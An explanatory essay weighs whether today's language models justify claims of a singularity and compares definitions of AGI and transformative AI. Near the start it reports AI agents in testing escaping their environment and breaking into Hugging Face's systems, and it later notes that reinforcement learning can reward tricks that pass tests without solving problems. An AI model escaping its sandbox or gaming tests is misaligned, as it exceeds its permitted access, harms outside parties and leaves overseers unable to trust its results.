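# Do today's language models justify talk of a singularity, and what would count as transformative AI?

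## What has been claimed, and what the words mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast for anyone to predict. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." In remarks reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he added that he had waited for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive".

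Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described this as the first autonomous attack of its kind, and most reports of Altman's remark presented it alongside this disclosure.

Altman was answering a question about what drives the heads of technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He described AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single moment that stands out as the tipping point. He had made a similar claim a year earlier in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can get back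 out.

Other heads of AI companies had used the word before him. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, ended the main presentation at Google's developer conference with a milder claim: "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Punto Informatico's *Di fronte alla singolarità* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which he imagines people looking back and realising where they had stood. A few hours later he said, in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he had chosen the line deliberately and that to him the word "means the era that we're in". The two remarks do not quite fit together, since being in the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead.

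Elon Musk, whose companies build the rival Grok models, made the stronger claim earlier. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* dates it to January 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* mentions a post on X a few weeks before Altman's interview, which is either a second post or the same one dated more loosely. The Week also reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV, drawing on Business Insider, reports the same dismissal.

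### What the systems are

All of these remarks concern products built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of simple repeated operations. It takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next "token", usually a word or part of a word. After "the kettle is", a model might give "on" a probability of 0.25 and "boiling" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write a sentence, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text.

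The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set by training. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network text that people wrote, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If "on" was right and the model gave it 0.25, the error is about 1.39. If the model had given it 0.5, the error would have been about 0.69. After a great many corrections, the weights encode grammar, a large stock of facts, and the ability to continue an argument or a computer program roughly as a competent person would.

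When someone uses a finished model, its weights normally stay fixed, and changing them requires the developer to train it again. The model's answers can draw on anything in the conversation, including documents or search results that other software has added. Products with a "memory" store notes and feed them back in as text. A model with fixed weights can therefore contribute to improvement only indirectly, by helping with the research, code or data that its developers use to train a successor. This matters for talk of a singularity because "AI that improves itself" suggests a machine that gets smarter as it runs.

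Predicting text teaches a model to imitate. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, which uses scores instead of examples. For a programming problem with automatic tests, the model might produce sixteen solutions, of which four pass. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the choices behind those four more likely and the choices behind the other twelve less likely. Because nobody has to show the model a solution, reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that no one wrote down for it. It has also made models much better at working through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. But it depends heavily on the score, and a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem scores as well as a real solution. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check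 the result, whereas a business plan or a piece of advice is harder to grade.

A chatbot is a language model inside a simple program. A person writes a message, the model generates a reply, and the person decides what to do next. An agent may use a model with exactly the same weights, but its program also gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model outputs a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to generate the next command. The loop continues until the model outputs a message saying the job is finished or the program reaches a limit.

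Engineers call the program surrounding a model a harness. Hassabis told Semafor that 2026 was the year he felt that "agents are starting to work". Google had just shown its own agent product, Antigravity 2.0, building a computer operating system without human help for under $1,000. According to Semafor, that job would once have taken teams of engineers months. Google gave the demonstration at its own event, so it does not replace an outside test.

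The flagship systems of late 2026 are language models that have gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and companies offer the same models as chatbots and as agents. Some also handle pictures, sound and video. Several agents can work together on one job. Altman discussed such "agent swarms" with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview published in October (Cheeky Pint, 2026). So when Altman speaks of the singularity, the machine he is referring to is a text predictor that has been trained further to succeed at tasks and that runs in a loop with tools.

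### Where the word comes from

The idea of a singularity came before the word. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

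Good's argument rests on the very strong premise that a machine beats the best human at everything, including machine design. It does not cover a machine that helps engineers or outdoes them at some of their work. Good also took for granted that designers would get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements became harder to find.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave "singularity" its present sense in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching singularity in human affairs, but Vinge thought he had meant ordinary technical progress rather than the creation of superhuman intelligence,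 which Vinge considered essential to the idea.

Self-improvement now figures in most popular definitions. ABC News explains the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, and IBTimes UK describes AI that surpasses human intelligence and then improves faster than people can predict or control. Many of Altman's critics likewise treat self-improvement as part of the meaning. Vinge's text is less tidy than that. The event that he calls the singularity is the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he lists four routes to it:

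- computers that become superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human mind.

Vinge treats self-improvement as a consequence, not as part of the list or the definition. He argues that once greater intelligence drives progress, that progress would probably include making still more intelligent entities, on a shorter and shorter timescale. Yet later in the paper, where he imagines how the singularity might fail to arrive, he calls this intellectual runaway "the essence of the Singularity". A critic who holds that there is no singularity without a runaway can therefore cite Vinge, but it is a misreading to say that he defined the word by self-improvement.

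Altman's claim is odd by either standard. He wrote in a 2025 essay that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", which implies that nobody had built it yet, and IBTimes UK reports that in the same year he expected AI to exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030. Unless he now thinks this has already happened, he is using "singularity" for the approach to Vinge's event. His essay also describes a transition that feels gradual to those living through it, whereas Vinge thought the old rules might fall away in the blink of an eye. People may use a word more loosely than its author did, but the looser claim is much easier to support, and evidence for it is not evidence for the stricter one.

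Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, gave another reading of Altman's remark in The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*. He took it to mean that AI "has become better than us at solving problems", and he thought recent mathematical results were good evidence for this. He warned that checking such results takes far longer than producing them. On this reading, a machine could be superhuman at some kinds of problem without any runaway progress. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. An exponential curve, like the one Altman described, never reaches such a point.

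### Artificial general intelligence

*'I think we've achieved AGI'*, in Tom's Guide, defines the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI is therefore a level of ability, whereas the singularity is an event or a period. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be well above that level. AGI has no universally accepted definition (Fortune, 2026), and it remains unsettled how wide the range of tasks must be and how to measure it.

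This leaves considerable room for interpretation. In March 2026 Huang, who dismisses talk of the singularity, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had proposed an unusual test, whether an AI could start a technology business and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang imagined a digital influencer or an app that suddenly caught on, so a single lucky product could pass. He did not claim that AI was ready to take over human decision-making in general. In TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, he says that he sees no researcher with "any reasonable ability to create god AI", by which he means a system that fully understands language, molecules, proteins and physics.

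Hassabis sets a far higher bar with his "Einstein test", which he described in an interview covered by La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis*. The test would limit a current frontier model's knowledge to what people knew in 1901 and check whether it could arrive by itself at what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Existing models have already learned the later physics, so developers would have to train a new one only on texts from 1901 or earlier. Hassabis thinks full AGI is only a few years away, and he doesn't expect the world to recognize it on any particular day.

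IBTimes UK reported that traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, gave an 11 per cent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive was announcing the singularity at around the same time. An announcement is a corporate decision and may come well before or after the capability. Even so, on Vinge's usage, a company would have to reach AGI before it could reach the singularity.

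### Three questions under one word

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a language model, which learned from text and scored tasks and whose weights stay fixed in use, could be intelligent in the general way that Good and Vinge had in mind. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, disagree with Altman mainly on this question. The Hugging Face intrusion is slightly relevant to it, because agents pursued a goal a long way without human direction. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, cites an expert who denies that the intrusion proves a singularity, and it is hard to see how one intrusion could.

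Whether a system is of the right kind is a separate question from how fast it improves and how much of that improvement it produces itself. Answering the second question requires measurements over time and some account of how the pace would change if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. A single impressive feat is not enough. A system of the right kind could improve slowly, or it could improve very fast because companies keep spending more on it, without a runaway in Good's sense.

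The term "transformative AI" refers to AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Economists who speak of a singularity usually mean something similar. Roytburg (2026) quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who forecasts "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard" over the next five years and adds that this is not yet the singularity. A survey that Halperin helped to run, of groups from the general public to AI researchers, found that most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Over ten years that would make the economy about 5 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, which would be a very large gain for one technology but far short of explosive growth. We could also infer little about a machine's intelligence from such a gain, since the steam engine remade the economy without any, and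 a far cleverer machine could change very little for years if firms were slow to adopt it.

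## What would count as transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky gave the term "transformative AI" its usual definition in May 2016. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, and he wanted a name for the kind of AI that a funder should care about most. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with a short version: AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a longer version, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

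- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition;
- AI systems that could do, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

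A system could meet the descriptions of AI scientists and AI workers through its abilities alone, before it had any effect on the world. Karnofsky points out that a system able to do research on its own might never do so, since human scientists working alongside it could reach the same results faster. A system able to do most of the world's paid work would count as soon as it existed, even if no firm had yet bought it. Only the description of AI-centred technology requires the world to have changed.

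The distinction is not exact, because the scientist test also has a clause about outcomes. People must later credit the technology the AI develops with a revolution, and nobody can know whether they will when the AI does the work. The jobs test has no such clause, so it is the only one of the three that someone could settle, at least in principle, by examining a machine.

Karnofsky's short definition of "transformative AI" concerns effects, while most of his longer one concerns capabilities. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong quotes the longer definition, but explains that the term refers to effects, whereas AGI and superintelligence refer to capabilities. Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter. So two people using different definitions can agree about what a machine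 can do, and about everything that has happened in the economy so far, and still disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be an easier standard to meet than AGI. A system that lacked many human abilities, or had nothing like human consciousness, would still qualify if it changed the world enough. He gives the example of AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Showing that a language model isn't intelligent in the way a person is therefore doesn't show that it can't be transformative.

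### How large a change

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the short definition think it sets a far lower bar than his organisation intended. He partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change.

To show how large a change was intended, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything the chart shows for the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. An AI that mattered as much as the computer would therefore fall well short of what Open Philanthropy called transformative, and so would one that an executive praises by comparing it to the internet.

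Karnofsky's comparison to the industrial revolution is vague because "comparable" could refer to the amount of change or to its speed. Historians date the industrial revolution in Britain from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, but Karnofsky set no time limit for AI. More recent writers tend to include speed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes transformative AI as technology that could bring change comparable to the industrial revolution, but with far greater speed and scope. Economists also warned, in a statement reported by Forbes (2026), of a transformation larger than the industrial revolution in a vastly shorter time. An AI that remade the world over 120 years would meet Karnofsky's definition but is not what these economists have in mind.

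Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that this could mean a change on that scale would be more or less unavoidable by then, but not necessarily visible. If no such change is visible in 2036, anyone checking the forecast would have to judge whether one had become unavoidable.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to replace the single comparison with a scale. They collected four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but left "radical" undefined. Another covered everything between a narrow task and superintelligence, which includes most of the field.

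Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start from practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources of its time. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that a great many people would probably die. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently altered the calculations of the great powers. Irreversibility alone is a weak test, though. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlasted the typewriters it was made for and is very hard to dislodge, but nobody thinks it transformed society. Their three levels differ in how many areas of life a change reaches and how extreme it is.

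- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. The analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- Transformative AI, with no adverb, could irreversibly change most important aspects of life and society. The analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and one sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI could do all this and also change the basic measures of human progress and well-being as radically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

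All three definitions refer to potential, so a technology can qualify before anyone has felt its effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the AI of their time could already reach the narrow level if states used it widely enough for surveillance. In a later revision of the paper, they named the continued scaling of language models as one plausible route to the middle level. They also noted that historians do not credit the industrial revolution to steam or any other single technology. A cluster of technologies seems to have been responsible, and AI may be better understood as a source of such clusters than as one invention.

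The scale is useful, but it gives "transformative" a second meaning. Karnofsky uses the word for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative". They use "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity, which are too small to qualify on Muehlhauser's account of the intended size. The sentence "language models are transformative" could therefore be true in one paper and false in the other, without any disagreement about language models.

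### How much of the work

Transformative AI can also be defined by how much human work it replaces, which is less vague than a definition based on history. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined it for a 2018 survey as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in a large portion of economically useful work, which they set at half or more. They said researchers had not agreed on the threshold.

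A 2018 survey of people attending three AI conferences received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. The questionnaire asked about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and never used the words "transformative AI". Tasks are smaller than jobs, so an AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyer. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5 per cent of human tasks in 2018, and that the figure would reach 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. The median respondent also gave a 50 per cent chance that AI systems could together do 90 per cent of human tasks within 25 years.

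The definition refers to the effect of replacing people, while the questions were about what would be feasible. The answer of 21.5 per cent is also hard to interpret because the respondents were giving impressions. It concerned the present, so someone could in principle have checked it, but nobody had a list of all the tasks in the world economy and a machine to test on them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey in which AI researchers were asked about "high-level machine intelligence". The median date for even odds was 45 years away. When the question was when AI would outperform people at all jobs, which was worded to be logically equivalent, the median was 120 years. The 75-year gap came from wording alone. A definition based on ability is firm only when someone specifies which tasks a system must do, how reliably, and who decides whether it has done them.

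*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines its subject more specifically than most. It was written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had described AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and set human cost at 25 dollars an hour, a deliberately generous figure above what 90 per cent of the world's workers earned. That amount had to cover running the model, a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the task needs one. They also took the contest to require systems in use at scale by 2043, so a convincing prototype would not be enough.

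They then listed impressive achievements that would not count as transformative. Self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job would not count, nor would language models that read and write as well as people and provide fluent chatbots for every major website. Even a machine as intelligent as a person, which advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers, would not count if it took too much computing power to run. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI when he co-wrote this list, but he was not speaking for the company.

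The forecast in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is low in large part because its definition is strict. It multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, to reach 0.4 per cent. The lowest of the ten, at 16 per cent, is for getting the cost of running the AI below 25 dollars an hour. Another, at 60 per cent, is for cheap and capable robots. Someone who dropped those two conditions and kept the other eight numbers would get about 4 per cent, without having changed any opinion about the progress of AI. The 0.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the chance of AI that is transformative in Karnofsky's looser sense.

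Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a still higher bar. They define transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets machines, unaided, do every economically valuable task better than people, and so fully automate human labour "if implemented". AI could therefore meet their definition without being deployed. They present Karnofsky's short definition as a restatement of their own, but the two can hardly be equivalent. Karnofsky introduced the term so that it could cover AI with large gaps in its abilities, and he expected it to be easier to satisfy than AGI. Within ten years, Growiec and Prettner were using it for what they call a somewhat higher bar than AGI, because they also require wide economic usefulness.

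Ability tests also share the weakness that a system can show an ability long before it can use it reliably. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compiled 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, the oldest made in 1940. By 2023, they judged 27 of them overoptimistic, and the other four were still open. Early demonstrations had repeatedly persuaded informed people that the problem was nearly solved, but cars still had to learn to handle the many unusual situations that arise on real roads. A later section considers whether systems that score well on today's benchmarks are reliable.

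### How fast the economy would grow

Economists often prefer to define transformative AI by its effect on growth. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's, used the term for AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which records her usage, puts this growth at roughly ten times the present rate. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30 per cent doubles in a little over two and a half.

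Erdil and Besiroglu gave a more careful definition in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They call growth explosive if world output in some year exceeds 130 per cent of its highest value in any earlier year. Using the earlier maximum excludes rapid recoveries from a collapse. If output fell from 100 to 70 in a catastrophe and then recovered to 95 in a year, it would grow by about 36 per cent that year, but the growth would not count as explosive because output would still be below its earlier peak. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even, and they warned against confidence in either direction.

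Growiec and Prettner give a reason for choosing a figure as high as 30 per cent that does not rest on simple extrapolation. In today's economy, production mostly requires both machines and workers. If a firm keeps buying computers but the number of employees stays the same, each extra computer adds less than the last. Growth therefore can't run far ahead of improvements in technology that make each worker more productive. If machines could do every essential task, including research, investment would add to the workforce as well as to the stock of equipment, because an economy can use its output to build more chips and robots but not more people. Output could then grow at close to the rate at which computing power accumulates, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 per cent a year historically.

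Growiec and Prettner state openly that the argument assumes that machines can replace people in all the essential tasks and that energy and other supporting equipment don't run short. The argument also implies only fast exponential growth, not a strict mathematical singularity in output, which they reject as physically impossible.

Other economists use the same term for something much milder. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical rate. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, so its growth captures better methods and technology. If the historical rate were 1 per cent a year, for example, the threshold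 would lie between 3 and 5 per cent. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but still a small fraction of what Cotra had in mind.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek have also used more than one kind of definition. For a conference in September 2025, they asked contributors to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* explains this as millions of systems, each at least as capable as the most brilliant people in almost every kind of mental work and 10 to 100 times as fast. This definition describes ability and includes no growth rate. *Transformative AI and Firms*, a chapter in the conference volume, assumes a set of capabilities that spread easily, an assumption that sceptics dispute. In 2026 the three economists helped to organise the statement with the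 comparison to the Industrial Revolution. Each definition suits its purpose, but a reader could easily think that evidence for one is evidence for the others.

A growth threshold has the great advantage of using numbers that statistical offices already publish. Its main drawback is that it can be applied only afterwards, so a government that wanted to prepare for transformative AI would learn of its arrival from the accounts for a year already over. The delay could be much longer, because firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Growiec and Prettner mention that there may be a long transition in which productivity stagnates or even falls, and during those years nobody could tell from the statistics whether transformative AI was on its way.

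Tests based on annual growth can also miss a transformation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites the historian Ian Morris for the point that another century of 3.5 per cent growth, the historical average for the world, would transform the economy. The economy would be about 31 times as large, but no year would pass a test that looks for 30 per cent growth.

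It is unclear what should be growing. This was Korinek's first question in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth. He noted that economists had defined domestic and world product from a human point of view. If AI systems came to use a large share of the world's resources to make things for other AI systems, statisticians would have to decide how much of that to count as output. Measuring output is already a problem on a smaller scale. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that current measures of GDP miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. AI could therefore make people considerably better off in ways that barely show up in GDP.

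How much economists appear to disagree also depends on the threshold chosen. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years, with people who think growth of over 30 per cent a year is plausible. At 30 per cent a year, an economy would be nearly 14 times as large after ten years. Most of the interesting possibilities lie between these extremes, including the productivity threshold of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A forecaster who rejects explosive growth can therefore still expect AI to be transformative by some economists' definitions.

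### One system under all the definitions

To see the differences more easily, suppose a company develops AI that can do all the work people do at a screen, as well as they do and at the same cost. It can write software, keep accounts, draft contracts and answer customers, but it can't lay bricks, nurse patients or repair a pipe. Suppose too that the work it can do earns 40 per cent of the world's wages, a figure invented for this example.

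| Definition | What decides it | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short version | Effect, compared with history | Nobody could say yet |
| Karnofsky, AI scientists | Ability, plus later credit | Perhaps, if the decisive technology needs no laboratory work |
| Karnofsky, jobs or wages | Ability at human cost | No: 40 per cent is less than half |
| Karnofsky, AI-centred technology | Effect, compared with history | Nobody could say yet |
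| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow level | Potential to change one domain for good | Yes, and it reaches well beyond one domain |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Potential to change most of life for good | Very probably |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level | Potential on the scale of the industrial revolution | Open to argument |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Half of economically useful work | No by wages, possibly yes by number of tasks |
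| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Nearly all valuable tasks, cheaply and at scale | No |
| Growiec and Prettner | Every valuable task, better than people | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Productivity growth | Depends on later costs and the speed of adoption |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | World output 30 per cent above its past peak within a year | Only with extraordinarily fast adoption |

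The system could reasonably be called AGI in the ordinary sense, since it matches people across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. But it clearly falls short of three of the twelve lines, and clearly or very probably crosses only two.

Several of the verdicts depend on details of wording. Karnofsky's jobs test also lets a system qualify by covering most full-time jobs instead of half of wages, but that would not help here. People who work at screens earn more than average, so 40 per cent of wages probably corresponds to well under 40 per cent of jobs. Counting distinct tasks, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did in their questionnaire, might change the verdict. Office work may well account for a larger share of distinct tasks than of pay, because a task counts once whether a thousand people do it or a hundred million.

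Karnofsky's choice of 2016 as a fixed base year is also sensible. If the share were measured using current wages, competition from a successful system would push down pay for screen work. The share of wages going to such work would then fall below 40 per cent, and the system would seem less important as more firms used it.

The scientist test is the hardest of the ability tests to apply. Most scientists do part of their work with their hands or depend on technicians who do, and "unaided" rules out human technicians. The system would therefore fail the test for a new drug or battery, but it might pass for a technology made entirely of software, such as AI itself. A system that could carry out all the research behind a better successor would come close to what Good described. A later section discusses whether AI can do this and how much difference it would make if other inputs stayed the same.

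Simple arithmetic shows why the growth thresholds give no fixed answer. Suppose an economy has 100 equally paid workers, 40 of them at screens, and labour is all that counts. If machines replace those 40 at exactly the same cost, the economy gains nothing at first, because the 40 move to other work and what they produce there pays for the machines. So at human cost, the price in the example and in Karnofsky's jobs test, the system would at first add nothing to growth.

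If the price falls almost to zero, all 100 people can do the remaining work, which previously occupied 60. If the economy needs screen work and other work in fixed proportions, and the 40 who move are as good at their new jobs as the people already there, output rises by a factor of 100/60, or about 67 per cent. This adds about 5.2 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years, 2.6 over twenty, and 1.3 over forty. With historical productivity growth of 1 per cent a year, the ten-year case would exceed the upper end of the threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, the twenty-year case only the lower end, and the forty-year case neither. To produce growth of 30 per cent a year, the entire change would have to happen in about two years, after which it would add nothing more to growth.

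The 67 per cent limit depends on the assumption of fixed proportions. The gain would be larger if abundant screen work could make up for a shortage of builders and nurses, for instance through better designs and scheduling, or if the system sped up research. But Agrawal and colleagues summarise an argument by the economist Ben Jones that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the pace of innovation even when intelligence is unlimited. Jones concludes that covering a broad range of tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few. If he is right, growth would depend more on the 60 per cent of work that the system can't do than on any further improvement in the other 40 per cent.

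## The view that language models are the wrong kind of system

A machine of any design could in principle meet these definitions, but several critics argue that a language model never will, or at least that it isn't the sort of machine Good and Vinge were writing about. Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, made this case most directly in July 2026, within days of Altman's remark. Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy have each described a different defect in language models. Karpathy does most of his programming with these models and thinks their defects can be fixed, whereas LeCun regards the whole approach as a dead end.

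### Frozen weights

Riemer and Peter start from the fact that a model's weights don't change while it is in use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was the same afterwards as before, they point out, and had learned nothing from the intrusion. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A singularity requires a machine that improves itself over and over again.
2. A language model can't change its own weights while it runs.
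3. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people begin, with new data that people have curated, tens of thousands of specialised chips and enormous amounts of energy.
4. So language models don't improve themselves in the way a singularity requires.

The second step is true of the products that companies sell today. The third needs qualifying, and Riemer and Peter partly qualify it themselves by granting that models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the software around them. People also don't have to curate all the data. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model r1 by using reinforcement learning on an earlier model, with that model's own attempts at hard problems as training data. People still chose the method and started the run.

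The weak point is the word "itself" in the first step. Good's machine designs better machines, but it doesn't have to alter its own workings, let alone do so while running. A laboratory whose models helped build their successors could fit his description even if no model changed after release, because the improvement would occur from one model to the next.

The strength of the objection then depends on how much people contribute to each round. If they supply the ideas, the process is ordinary engineering with good tools. If they only give the order to start, "human-initiated" is accurate but not much of an objection. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI said in a livestream that the largest version of its GPT-5.6 model, Sol, had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller version, Luna. Post-training covers the stages after a model has learned to predict text. The statement is weak evidence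 of autonomy because it doesn't specify how much OpenAI's engineers had prepared beforehand, but it does describe a loop in which a person might do very little. A later section examines how far AI has taken over AI research.

### Learning on the job

Frozen weights also cause a practical problem that doesn't depend on how the singularity is defined. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, described it in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Companies would like to use agents as they use employees or interns, he said, but agents lack continual learning, the ability to keep building on what they have learned: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Most jobs depend on things people learn while doing them, so a system that doesn't retain what it learns can't fill the job, however well it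 does each separate task. Karpathy expected this and the other shortcomings of agents to take about ten years to fix, though he admitted that the figure was mostly intuition.

Developers can't simply leave training switched on. New training changes the same weights that store what a network already knows, so learning something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes more gradually. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

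Language models do have their context, the text available to them during a session. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Patel roughly estimated the difference for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have about 0.07 bits of storage per token. Each token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of stored intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. This ratio helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its context, although storage isn't the same as knowledge.

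Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports that people who are optimistic about the laboratories' present methods think a model might learn a job without any change to its weights if it could hold six months of experience in its context. They grant that models need far more examples than people do, about a million times as many on Patel's figure, but argue that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. One obstacle is memory, since at 320 kilobytes per token, a context of ten million tokens would need 3.2 terabytes for a single worker, though Patel notes that newer designs can hold far longer contexts.

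Patel sees another obstacle in how models acquire skills. A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a software project, and a program can score them all, but they can't practise the same purchase a thousand times on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour. He thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary computer programs than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A firm's habits, customers and unwritten rules would presumably be even harder to copy.

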